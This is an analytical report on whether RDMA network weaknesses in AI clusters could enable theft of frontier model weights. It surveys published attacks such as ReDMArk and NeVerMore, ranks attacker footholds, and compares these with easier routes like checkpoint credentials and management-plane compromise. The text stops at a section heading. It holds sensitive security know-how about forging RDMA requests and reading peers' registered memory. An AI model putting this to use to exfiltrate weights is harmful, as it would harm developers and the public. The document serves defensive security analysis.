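# How much RDMA memory attacks matter for frontier model weight theft

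## What is RDMA, and where in a cluster are a model's weights?

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one computer's network card read or write another computer's memory without involving the second computer's processor. Operators of AI clusters adopted it from scientific supercomputing because training a large model requires thousands of accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors or GPUs, that do the arithmetic) to exchange data constantly, and conventional networking is too slow for that. RDMA commonly runs over InfiniBand, which is a separate networking standard, or over Ethernet using RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

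RDMA gets much of its speed by bypassing software that would otherwise sit between the network and memory, including some that performed security checks. Researchers, including Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues in *ReDMArk* (2021), have found ways past the remaining checks. An AI developer might worry that an attacker could use such a weakness to copy a model's weights out of memory. Judging that risk requires knowing how an RDMA read works and where in a cluster the weights are.

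### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When the model runs, it combines its input with these numbers, layer after layer, to produce its output, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Weights are expensive to make. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its report on protecting weights.

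A thief avoids that cost. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model. One is computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the numbers fit into, which a thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without any contact with the developer, whose usage monitoring and account bans cover only its own service. The developer also can't recall a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

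A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, according to RAND, so they are harder to smuggle out than a design document and too big to fit on any single accelerator.

### One read, from start to finish

In conventional networking, a request for data passes through the receiving machine's operating system to a program, which decides what to send back. The operating system and the program can each refuse or log the request, but an RDMA request bypasses both.

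Suppose a program on server A needs data from the memory of server B. A program on B must first make a region of memory available by registering it with B's network card. Registration fixes the region in physical memory, so that the operating system cannot move it to disk, and gives the card the table that translates the program's addresses into physical ones. Registering a large region is slow. *NP-RDMA* (2023) reports about 120 seconds for 300 gigabytes. Programmers therefore have a reason to register sparingly, but registering memory in advance avoids this delay when the data is transferred.

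Registration produces two keys, a local key for programs on B and a remote key for other machines. The remote key is a number that incoming requests must include to reach the region. B's program also sets permissions on the region, such as read-only, and places it in a protection domain. A connection can use a region only if both are in the same protection domain, as *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) explains.

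A and B then set up the connection. Each end has a queue pair, with one work queue for outgoing operations and one for incoming operations. B's program sends A's program the address of the region and its remote key, usually in an ordinary message. If B is going to verify A's identity, it should do so at this stage. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) presents a storage system that works this way, with authentication on a slow control channel and bulk data on a separate RDMA path.

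From here B's software has no further part. A's program places a read request in its queue, and A's card sends B's card a packet that contains the address, the amount of data wanted and the remote key. B's card then makes several checks:

- The packet must belong to a live connection and bear the sequence number the card expects.
- On InfiniBand, its partition key (a label that decides which machines may talk to each other) must match one that the card holds.
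- The remote key must correspond to a region in the same protection domain as the connection.
- The region must permit reads, and the requested addresses must lie inside it.

If everything matches, the card fetches the data over the server's internal bus and sends it to A. Engineers call this a one-sided read. B's processor does not carry out the read and is not notified of it.

### What the card does not check

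None of those checks establishes who sent the request. The card accepts the remote key from whoever presents it. NVIDIA, which makes most of the InfiniBand equipment in AI clusters, describes InfiniBand's keys slightly inconsistently in its security guidelines. It says they "authenticate the initiator of a request", but also calls them access tokens with no role in cryptography. The second description is accurate, because the card can tell from a key only that the sender knows a number, not how the sender learned it.

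Zhu and colleagues write that a valid remote key and the target address suffice for remote access, without any higher-level authentication. This is slightly simplified, because the request must also arrive on a connection in the right protection domain. A leaked key is useless to a machine that has no such connection and cannot forge one. NVIDIA points out that the key check is built into the card's silicon, and that even an attacker who controls the whole server cannot switch it off. This is a real strength, but the check does not stop an attacker who has obtained a valid key.

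The basic protocols do not encrypt traffic either. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE exposes both the headers and the contents of its packets. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted variant called sRDMA in 2020, say that an eavesdropper on the network can read and alter RDMA traffic in general. Since the remote key travels inside the packets, the eavesdropper sees it too. Operators can add encryption, with some overhead.

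RDMA activity is only partly logged. InfiniBand hardware drops a message and records the event when a value in the packet is wrong, so failed attempts can leave traces. When a read passes every check, B's operating system has nothing to record. Counters on cards and switches still measure the volume of traffic, but defenders cannot use them to distinguish theft from normal traffic unless they know what normal traffic looks like.

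These gaps made sense where the technology began. Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, describes InfiniBand as a product of environments with many users but a single trusted administration, where nobody designed for hostile tenants. A cluster that belongs to one AI developer may still resemble those environments, unlike a cloud whose customers fully control their rented servers.

### The networks of a cluster

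An AI cluster has several networks, which vary by design, and RDMA runs on only some of them. Oracle distinguishes a front-end network, a back-end network and the links between accelerators. NVIDIA's *data center architecture* adds a separate management network to these three, and the reference design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* has a separate storage fabric.

| Network | What it joins | Relation to the weights |
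|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | Servers, other data-centre services and sometimes the internet; in many designs storage too | Weights may arrive from storage this way, and a stolen copy may leave this way |
| Back-end fabric | Servers and accelerators across racks, over InfiniBand or RoCE | Carries RDMA between machines that hold parts of the model |
| Accelerator links, such as NVLink | Accelerators within a server or a rack | Carry data between parts of the model, without RDMA |
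| Storage network | Servers and storage, where the design separates it from the front end | Carries stored copies of the model, sometimes over RDMA |
| Management network | Administrators' systems and the hardware they configure | Normally carries no weights, but controls the machines that do |

NVLink is separate from the back-end fabric, though the two are easy to confuse. It lets one accelerator use another's memory almost as if it were its own, through ordinary load and store instructions instead of requests through a network card. It is faster than the fabric but has a much shorter reach, typically one server or one rack. Weaknesses in RDMA's access checks don't directly affect NVLink.

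The division also limits who can attempt an RDMA read. Someone on the public internet or on an employee's laptop in the office normally cannot send one to a training server, because the request has to come from a machine connected to the fabric or from something else that can put packets onto it.

### Where the weights are

While a model runs, its weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory inside the accelerator's package. Zhu and colleagues list 186 gigabytes of HBM for NVIDIA's B200, compared with 80 for the H100 a generation earlier. One terabyte of weights would need at least six B200s, not counting memory for the model's working data. Developers therefore split large models across accelerators, each holding part of the weights.

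Weights are distributed differently for serving than for training. A small model can be served from one accelerator, while a large one may fit in a single server of eight accelerators or a single rack. An operator who runs many copies of the model in parallel will have the full set of weights in many places. A rack of 72 accelerators, each with the B200's memory capacity, would hold about 13 terabytes, so the parts of even a very large model could communicate mainly over NVLink and use the back-end fabric less.

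Training takes much more memory than inference and uses far more machines. The extra memory is needed because the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) keeps its own running records alongside them. In some training schemes, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices of each layer from its peers when it needs them, so weights continually cross the fabric during normal operation. Splitting the weights up this way makes the whole model harder to steal, but how much harder depends on what else the intruder can reach.

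The weights also exist outside the accelerators. During training, the system periodically saves a checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights and often of the optimiser's state, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. The finished model is also stored as files. When a server loads those files, the weights usually pass through host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its main processor, on the way to HBM. The server may keep a copy in host memory for a while to speed up a restart.

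RDMA may also be involved in loading weights from storage. Zhu and colleagues describe 3FS, a file system from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that uses RDMA to load model parameters and save checkpoints. One deployment of 180 storage servers reached a combined read rate of 6.6 tebibytes per second. 3FS does not place data directly in GPU memory, but other software, such as the toolkit *uGDS* (2026), moves data straight from solid-state drives into GPU memory. Weights loaded this way can skip host memory.

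### Which copies RDMA can reach

A one-sided read can reach only memory that a program has registered. A checkpoint on a drive is not registered memory, even if the storage system uses RDMA to move it. The buffers that the checkpoint passes through may be registered, and would be exposed to such reads only while the registration lasts.

RDMA originally dealt with host memory, but a technology called GPUDirect RDMA extends it to the accelerator's HBM. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* documentation describes it as a direct path between a GPU and another device, such as a network card, on the server's internal bus. The driver module in NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* gives network cards read and write access to GPU memory over both InfiniBand and RoCE. Zhu and colleagues describe how this would work in a planned extension of their storage system. The application would register buffers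 in GPU memory, obtain keys for them through the driver module, and send the addresses, sizes and remote keys to the other machine. That machine could then address the GPU's memory directly, as it would host memory.

*SigmaTrace* (2026) describes newer systems in which the GPU itself starts network transfers and keeps the work queues in its own memory. The requesting machine's CPU is then outside the data path too, so monitoring software on that machine would seem to have less to observe.

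GPUDirect RDMA makes it possible to register HBM, but training software may not register the part that holds the weights. It might register only a set of transfer buffers and copy intermediate results in and out of them. This exposes whatever is in the buffers, which in some training schemes includes slices of the weights in transit. Alternatively, it might register the memory that holds the weights, which avoids the extra copy but exposes the weights stored there. Frontier developers publish little about which approach they use, so any estimate of what an RDMA memory attack could obtain is uncertain.

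### The steps of a theft, and who might attempt one

RAND divides the theft of weights into reaching them, gaining access to them and exfiltrating them. An RDMA memory attack is chiefly a way of gaining access, by reading the weights. The attacker must already have a position on or near the fabric, and the attack copies the weights only to another machine in the same cluster, so the attacker still has to get the copy out of the developer's control.

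How hard each step is depends on who attempts it. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions. OC1 is roughly one person of limited expertise with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, but the class also includes insiders, who have far less money but may already have access to sensitive systems. OC4 is a state-backed operation with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The security levels SL1 to SL5 match these classes. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely thwart OC3 attackers. SL5 is worded more weakly, as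 a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

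## What foothold does an RDMA memory attack need?

The main published RDMA memory attacks all start from inside the network. The least demanding need an ordinary user account on a machine with an RDMA card. Others need administrator rights on a machine or control of the network. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that several of the card's checks fail against such attackers, but they tested storage systems and other general applications. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated reading a large model's weights this way.

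### Warnings before the attacks

*RFC 5042* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007), an internet standard on the security of a related family of RDMA protocols, lists several ways in which one machine could learn more than it should about another's memory. It might probe past the end of a buffer, read stale data left by an earlier transfer, or use a valid access token to reach data that nobody meant to share. A legitimate peer could try all of these without forging anything.

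*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) argued that an attacker could guess both the remote key and the address of a memory region, and that storage systems made this easier by registering a small number of large regions. It left real attacks to future work. *Pythia* (2019) carried out a limited one, in which an ordinary client on a separate machine timed its own RDMA requests to learn whether a victim had recently used a particular piece of data. This worked because the network card, a Mellanox ConnectX-4 then common in data centres, keeps some recently used records in a small internal memory and responds faster when the record it needs is there. Such an attack reveals which data someone used, but not the contents of that data, which a weight thief would need.

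### ReDMArk: attackers on other machines

Rothenberger and colleagues studied RDMA's weaknesses systematically in *ReDMArk*, using cards from Broadcom and from Mellanox, which is now part of NVIDIA. They considered attackers in four positions. Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, a 2022 paper on defences, describe them in roughly these terms:

- An ordinary user on another machine. This attacker can run any RDMA program and connect to services that accept the connection, but cannot forge packets or listen to the network.
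- An administrator on another machine, who can forge packets. A customer who rents a whole physical server is in this position, and so is an intruder who has taken over the cloud's own software.
- An attacker who controls the network between the machines.
- An attacker who has already compromised the machine that holds the data, for instance with malware, and uses RDMA to copy the data off it.

Taranov and Rothenberger, who released the study's code, list ten vulnerabilities. Six concern numbers that an attacker should not be able to predict. Three of them are weaknesses in how cards generate remote keys, and the others concern memory addresses, connection numbers and starting packet sequence numbers. The remaining four are broader. RDMA protocols have no built-in encryption or authentication, and they give defenders little help in detecting attacks. Many applications put all their connections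 in a single protection domain. A feature called implicit on-demand paging lets a program expose its entire address space with one registration, so a single key can give access to all of it.

The card checks each request's connection, sequence number, address and key. If these are predictable, an attacker can guess them and get a request accepted without learning any secret. According to Xing and colleagues, an attacker could try every possible sequence number in 10 seconds on a Mellanox card and 23 seconds on a Broadcom card.

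The study implemented six attacks, of which three involve memory access and three involve denial of service, which means stopping or slowing a service for its legitimate users.

| Attack | Position it needs | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet injection by impersonation | Administrator on another machine | The card could not establish who sent a packet, and the numbers it relied on were predictable | Forged requests on someone else's connection |
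| Unauthorised memory access | Ordinary user on another machine | Remote keys were predictable, and applications kept all clients in one protection domain | Access to other clients' memory |
| Silent copying from a compromised machine | Control of the machine that holds the data | No access check failed, but the machine's software had no record of the reads | Data leaves without a software log |
| Forcing a connection into an error state | Administrator on another machine | The same weaknesses as in packet injection | Denial of service |
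| Using up a card's connections | Ordinary user on another machine | Nothing capped one client's share | Denial of service |
| Overloading the card | Ordinary user on another machine | Nothing capped one client's share | Slower service for everyone else |

Unauthorised memory access is the attack closest to weight theft. The attacker is a legitimate client of some service and has its own connection, so the data comes back to the attacker. Protection domains are meant to keep clients apart, but they help only if the application uses more than one. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used more than one protection domain, and none used memory windows, a finer control that can tie access to a single connection.

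This attack still needs a service that accepts the attacker's connection and holds weights in registered memory. A storage service that many teams share might qualify if it keeps recently loaded checkpoints in memory. A training process that connects only to a fixed list of peers would be a much harder target.

Silent copying requires the most access, because the attacker must already control the machine. That attacker can usually read its memory anyway, and RDMA adds a quiet way to move the data to a neighbouring machine. The denial-of-service attacks don't expose any weights, but they could waste a lot of a developer's computing time. In one of them, one or two attacking machines cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten.

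### NeVerMore: an ordinary user on the victim's own machine

ReDMArk's packet injection needed administrator rights. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who shares a machine with the victim can inject packets without them. The attack targeted NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use solid-state drives in another machine almost as if they were its own. An AI developer could keep checkpoints on such drives.

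In the main scenario that Taranov and colleagues consider, the attacker has an ordinary user account, obtained legitimately, on a machine at one end of the victim's connection. The attacker and the victim share one physical network card, with no virtualisation to separate them. The attacker cannot eavesdrop on the victim's connection or open its own connection to the storage server. Taranov and colleagues describe this situation as common in private clusters that use RDMA and networked drives.

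An operating system normally stops one user's program from sending packets on another user's connection. RDMA programs give their requests directly to the network card, so the card would have to enforce this separation, and none of the cards in the study did. They let a second program set up an endpoint with the same destination as an existing connection. The receiving card could not distinguish the two, because an RDMA packet identifies the connection it is going to but not the one it came from. An ordinary user could therefore add requests to any connection on the local card, including those of the operating system's kernel.

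The attacker also had to know the connection's number. The team tested 31 cards, covering three Mellanox models and two Broadcom models, and all of them assigned these numbers in a predictable order. Sequence numbers were not much of an obstacle either, because the team's tool could try all of them in under two seconds on one of the newer cards.

The attack worked on both RoCE and InfiniBand. Engineers had considered InfiniBand packets impossible to forge because the cards offer no direct way to send hand-made ones. The attack also worked over RoCE connections that the administrator had encrypted with IPsec, a common standard for protecting internet traffic, because users who share a card also share the encrypted channel.

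NeVerMore used injection and related weaknesses to build seven attacks on networked storage. Three of them let an ordinary user overwrite any block on a remote drive regardless of file permissions, corrupt data while a server was saving it, and change what a server received when it read from the drive. The other four disconnected or slowed the storage. One slowed a connection from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04, though it needed administrator rights.

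In a second scenario, the attacker had administrator rights on a different machine, and IPsec was not in use. On InfiniBand, the attacker's machine had to take over another machine's network address. Only the fabric's manager is supposed to assign addresses, and it did correct the change, but this could take several seconds, which was long enough for the injection.

None of these attacks copies data out, possibly because the attacker cannot receive the target's replies. The team's tool never received acknowledgements from the target, presumably because the target's card sent them to the connection that the attacker was imitating. If an attacker forged a request to read weights, the card would probably send them to the legitimate user too, and the thief would need another way to collect them. NeVerMore is therefore better evidence that an intruder could sabotage data than that one could steal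 it.

Unauthorised writes may still matter to a thief, because they can change what a victim machine runs. In their 2020 paper proposing sRDMA, Taranov and colleagues warned that an attacker who tampers with remote updates to program code in memory can inject their own code.

NeVerMore also compared two widely used storage programs and showed how much the risk depends on the software. The Linux kernel's driver registers memory for each transfer and deregisters it afterwards, so a key is valid only briefly. SPDK, a storage toolkit built for speed, registers its memory once and uses the same key throughout. The team could falsify data in SPDK's memory fairly easily, but the Linux driver mostly resisted that attack. AI programmers face a similar choice. Because registration is slow, they have a reason to keep the same buffers registered for a whole training run, and a key that an attacker learns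 on the first day might then work for weeks.

### What must hold before anyone can read weights

Whatever the attacker's position, an unauthorised RDMA read of weights depends on four conditions:

- There is a route, meaning that the network will carry packets from the attacker's machine to the target.
- The attacker has a live connection in the right protection domain, or can imitate one and collect the replies.
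- The attacker has a valid key for a region that permits reading, and knows the address.
- The region contains weights at that moment.

ReDMArk and NeVerMore weakened the second and third conditions. They assumed that a route existed and did not test whether an AI system's registered memory contains weights. Permissions usually get too little attention here. If a training program moves data by having each machine write into its neighbours' buffers, the neighbours don't need to grant read permission. An attacker with a valid key to such a buffer could corrupt the training run but could not use that key to copy anything.

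### A ladder of footholds

The table lists possible footholds roughly by how deep inside the cluster they are. This is not a strict ranking of difficulty. For example, a technician might find it easier to attach a tap to a cable than to become an administrator.

| Foothold | RDMA access it could give | What else must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the data centre | None directly | The attacker first reaches a machine on the fabric | Inferred from how the networks work |
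| A co-tenant's machine | Reads from a shared service, or forged requests if the tenant is an administrator | A route between tenants, a usable connection, a readable key and registered weights | Laboratory attacks from a comparable position; theft of weights inferred |
| An unprivileged process on a cluster node | Forged requests on connections that use the same card | A shared card, a live connection to a machine with registered weights, a key and a way to collect replies | Forged writes shown in the laboratory; theft of weights inferred |
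| An administrator on a node | Forged requests to other machines, and use of the node's own connections and keys | A route, and peers that expose weights for reading | Forgery shown in the laboratory; theft of weights inferred |
| Control of a card, switch or fabric manager | Depends on the device, from traffic in transit to a new route | Unencrypted traffic for a switch; a connection and key for a fabric manager; access to the right memory for a card | Weakness against a hostile network documented; theft of weights inferred |
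| A physical tap | A copy of the traffic on one link | Unencrypted traffic, with weights crossing that link | Exposure follows from the protocols; theft of weights inferred |

Someone outside the data centre starts with no RDMA access. InfiniBand does not use internet addressing, so a packet from the internet cannot reach an InfiniBand card directly. The current version of RoCE travels inside ordinary internet packets, so routers could in principle carry it in from outside, but the operator's network layout prevents this. Exposing a back-end fabric to the internet would be a serious mistake, and the attacker would still need a connection and a key. An outsider would more plausibly break into a machine on the fabric first.

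A co-tenant is much closer to having the necessary foothold. Someone who rents a whole server in a GPU cloud is its administrator, and so can attempt the forgery that ReDMArk demonstrated. Zhu and colleagues warn that misconfiguration, overly broad memory regions or leaked keys could let one tenant read or corrupt another's data, but they did not demonstrate this. The co-tenant also needs a route into another customer's part of the fabric, which the operator's segmentation should block. They may also need a service that accepts connections from both customers. Shared storage could be such a service, but another customer's training job would not normally accept a connection from the co-tenant.

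Recent research on co-tenants mostly concerns performance. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how a malicious tenant can exhaust a shared network card, slowing other tenants' containers (packaged programs that run side by side on one machine). In *MTRDMA* (2026), attacks of this kind degraded a victim's performance by 94.5 per cent, and the paper's defence reduced the loss to 0.08 per cent. These results show that tenants can interfere with one another through a shared card, but not that they can read one another's memory. A developer with a cluster to itself has no such co-tenants.

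NeVerMore's main scenario is an attacker running an unprivileged process on a cluster node. In an AI cluster, the process might be a compromised monitoring tool or a malicious package installed as a dependency. It would need to share a network card with something worth attacking. Large training jobs often use whole servers, so a node may run fewer of other users' processes than one in a university cluster, but it still runs storage, logging and management software beside the job. If the malicious process runs under the same account as the training job, it may not need RDMA, since operating systems often let a user's programs inspect one another's memory.

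An attacker who controls a process in the training job, or who has administrator access to one of its nodes, can read from the node's peers without forging anything. The node already has live connections to those peers and holds keys that they sent it for legitimate use. The peers' cards would accept the attacker's reads because the reads meet the cards' rules for authorisation. The published attacks mostly ignore this route.

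Better random numbers would do little to stop this intruder. Its access depends on which memory the peers have registered, for how long, and with which permissions. If they expose the weights for reading, one compromised node could read parts of the model from several others. This is an inference from how RDMA works, but it relies on fewer failures than any of the forgery attacks. An administrator on a node outside the job doesn't have the keys to this memory and would have to forge RDMA requests, as in ReDMArk and NeVerMore's second scenario.

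An attacker who controls a switch can see the traffic that passes through it, including remote keys and any weights in transit, and could also alter packets. ReDMArk covers this kind of attacker in its third position and concludes that RDMA's existing protections are insufficient against it.

A fabric manager assigns addresses and decides which machines may communicate. NVIDIA treats the InfiniBand version, the subnet manager, as central to network security, along with authentication keys and partitions. An attacker who controlled it might create a route between machines that the operator had separated, but would not automatically gain a connection to a training process or a key to its memory.

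A compromised network card is potentially worse, because the card itself performs the access checks. Malicious firmware might skip them and read any memory the server's internal bus lets the card reach. But to install such firmware, the attacker must defeat the manufacturer's protections, and the attacks in NeVerMore used the cards' normal interfaces instead. This foothold is the most speculative, and few attackers other than well-resourced states are likely to try it.

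A physical tap requires access to the cables but no account on any machine. The attacker copies the signal on one link and records it. RDMA traffic is normally unencrypted, and NeVerMore shows that connection secrets can be read from captured traffic because RDMA's standard connection software sends them in plain text. A passive tap is eavesdropping and gives the attacker no way to request memory. It collects only what crosses that cable, though some training schemes send weights across the fabric continually. The attacker also has to store the recording and make sense of it later.

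### From the laboratory to a model's weights

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated reading a large model's weights from HBM across a production fabric. An obscure or unpublished demonstration could exist, and an attacker who had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. Academic researchers also rarely have the chance to attack a frontier developer's cluster. The lack of a public demonstration is therefore only weak evidence that the attack would fail.

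The pieces of such an attack exist separately. ReDMArk showed unauthorised access to memory, and NeVerMore showed that an ordinary user can interfere with someone else's connection. GPUDirect RDMA extends RDMA to registered GPU memory. If a program registers the part of HBM that holds its weights, there is no obvious reason the network card's checks would work better there than for host memory. But to combine these pieces, an attacker would need to know how a particular developer's software lays out its memory, and we cannot learn from laboratory experiments on general-purpose applications how often that software exposes anything useful.

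The newest Mellanox card in the NeVerMore study was a ConnectX-6 Dx, and AI clusters have since moved to later generations. The researchers told Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the working group behind the storage protocol about the flaws before publishing. It is not publicly known whether later cards or drivers fixed them.

Predictable keys and connection numbers should be among the easier flaws to fix, because a manufacturer could change how its cards generate them. NeVerMore still found predictable connection numbers on every card it tested, but its first version appeared in February 2022, only six months after ReDMArk, so this is weak evidence about the cards on sale today.

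The lack of a source in RDMA packets is harder to fix. Taranov and colleagues considered a firmware update that would prevent two local connections from having the same destination, but warned that it might make connections slower to create and could help an attacker discover where other users' connections lead. Their stronger proposals were to add the source to every packet or introduce a secure transport, and both would change the InfiniBand architecture. Manufacturers can't easily do that on their own, because cards from different generations and companies have to work together.

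Later papers still describe the weaknesses in the present tense. *RoCE BALBOA*, from 2025, calls RoCE's keys and sequence checks insufficient, and Zhu and colleagues raise similar concerns about keys in the same year. Both rely on earlier research for these claims, and neither tests whether current cards have these weaknesses. The papers show that specialists do not consider the problem solved, but not that the original attacks still work.

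A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing whether the cards in its own cluster still produce predictable keys and accept duplicate connections, and by inspecting which memory regions its training and serving software registers, with what permissions and for how long. The inspection is probably more useful, because an intruder on a node that belongs to the job can use valid keys even if they are unpredictable.

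## Does an intruder inside the cluster have easier ways to the weights?

Anyone who can attempt an RDMA memory attack already has an account, a machine or a device inside the cluster, and most of these footholds also offer an easier way to the weights. An administrator can read the memory of their own machine, and someone with the right stolen identity can copy a checkpoint. The main exception is an intruder who has only an ordinary process on a node. The operating system blocks most of that intruder's simpler routes, but it does not supervise RDMA traffic.

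RDMA's weaknesses can therefore be real and still add little to the risk of theft. They add to it when an attacker with the necessary foothold would get the weights from there through RDMA but not by other means. They may also add to it when another route would work but would be more likely to set off an alarm.

### How feasible are the common routes?

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, difficult kinds of access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (such as bribery).

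RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and national security officials, and used their opinions to score each attack vector for each of its five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft.

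The table lists the scores most relevant to an intruder in a cluster. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed.

| Attack vector in RAND's 2024 list | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
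| Finding additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Encryption or authentication flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

RDMA memory attacks have no entry of their own. The closest entry is probably encryption or authentication flaws, because the attacks in ReDMArk and NeVerMore relied on cards that could not verify who sent a request. That vector scores 2 for OC3 and 3 for OC4 and OC5, while expanding illegitimate access, for instance from an ordinary account to an administrator's, scores 5 for all three.

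Attackers who could carry out an obscure attack also tend to have the most alternatives. Thirteen of the 38 attack vectors score 4 or 5 for OC3, and 29 do for OC5. A state agency with the expertise to attack a developer's fabric can also bribe employees, tamper with suppliers and find zero-days, so it would need a particular reason to prefer RDMA.

These scores probably overstate how easy the common routes are at a frontier developer, because RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with security at about SL1. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, though some were well below that. She co-leads an industry group working towards SL5 but presented this as her own estimate. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each class, so a high score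 for OC3 may apply to insiders but not to criminal groups, or the reverse.

RAND's 2026 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extends the 2024 framework for weights without replacing it. It lists 44 vectors, including attacks on network components, which the 2024 list did not name separately. Its experts judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering and tampering with software that a developer uses. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs a score of only 1 for tampering with such software. The newer ratings don't transfer directly to weights because they concern the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques behind a model, which are spread across laptops, documents and conversations.

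### An administrator on a node that runs the model

An administrator on a node can inspect or change almost any program running there, including one that has weights loaded. An intruder with administrator rights can copy the node's share of the model locally, without a remote key or a forged packet. RDMA could help only with the part of the model stored on other nodes, which may be small.

When developers serve a model to users, a single server may hold all of its weights. A server with eight B200 accelerators has about 1.5 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold a one-terabyte model with room left for working data. An intruder with administrator access to such a server can get the whole model from it.

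Training usually involves many more machines. If a developer splits a two-terabyte model evenly across 16 servers, each holds 125 gigabytes, or about 6 per cent. In some training schemes, accelerators fetch slices from their peers, so the whole model passes through the server's memory during normal work and the administrator can save each slice as it arrives. In others, each server keeps its own layers and sends its neighbours only intermediate results, so the administrator gets 6 per cent locally and needs another way to reach the rest.

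An intruder with administrator access to one node might get the rest of the model by reading from the node's peers over RDMA, if those peers expose their weights for reading. But the node also has to load its weights when the job starts or recovers from a failure, so it probably holds credentials for the checkpoint storage. The intruder could use those credentials to copy the whole model. A developer could prevent this by allowing each node to load only its own slice, but it is not publicly known how many do.

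Confidential computing is an important exception, because it is designed to keep even the host's administrator out of a running workload's memory. RAND includes it only at SL4 and above, and then only "when available". In Thiergart's estimate, most of the developers had not reached SL4.

### A stolen identity with access to checkpoints

An intruder can also copy the weights from a saved checkpoint instead of reading them from the model's working memory. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an analysis of gaps in common security standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a checkpoint as "a portable copy of the model". Someone who steals credentials with read access to checkpoints can copy them as files, even from a machine that isn't on the back-end fabric.

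A checkpoint is also easier to use than weights read from memory. It is complete and in a format that the developer's own software can load. Someone who reads slices from running accelerators has to work out how to reassemble them. During training, the weights change at every step, so slices read at different times may not match exactly. A checkpoint avoids this problem, though the differences may be too small to matter late in a run.

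Researchers and evaluation systems may need to read checkpoints to test them, and serving systems need the finished model. An intruder could target any of their accounts, and each extra copy may have weaker protection than the original. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

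Developers can make this route much harder. RAND's recommended measures at SL2 include keeping weights only on servers, logging sensitive interactions and monitoring copies across the network. At SL3, authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and several people must approve especially sensitive actions. A researcher's stolen password would then give access to the model but not to the weight file.

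It's unclear how far developers have done this for checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. Many data-centre standards predate clusters of this kind, so a developer could comply with them and still give too many identities access to its checkpoints. The Foundation recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

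### The management plane

The management plane offers an intruder wider access than a single node does. The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis includes four kinds of system in it:

- baseboard management controllers, which are small separate computers that let staff control a server remotely;
- orchestration, the software that assigns jobs to machines;
- firmware management;
- fabric management.

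The analysis calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier", because an attacker who compromises part of it may be able to spread across the cluster. An intruder who controls orchestration, for example, might run a program with the same rights as the training job, or become an administrator on many nodes at once. This would overcome the limit facing an administrator of a single node, who has only 6 per cent of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating management networks and classifying them as Tier 0, its most sensitive class of system.

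The analysis covers clusters that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single tenant. With no co-tenants, an RDMA memory attack is more likely to start with an intruder who gets in through staff accounts or administrative systems.

That weakens the case for treating RDMA as a separate danger. An intruder who controlled the fabric manager might use it to open a route for an RDMA attack, but management systems often share administrators and credentials, so the intruder may also be close to controlling the machines themselves. If the developer separates its administrative roles well, the intruder would have fewer alternatives to an RDMA attack.

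### An ordinary process without special rights

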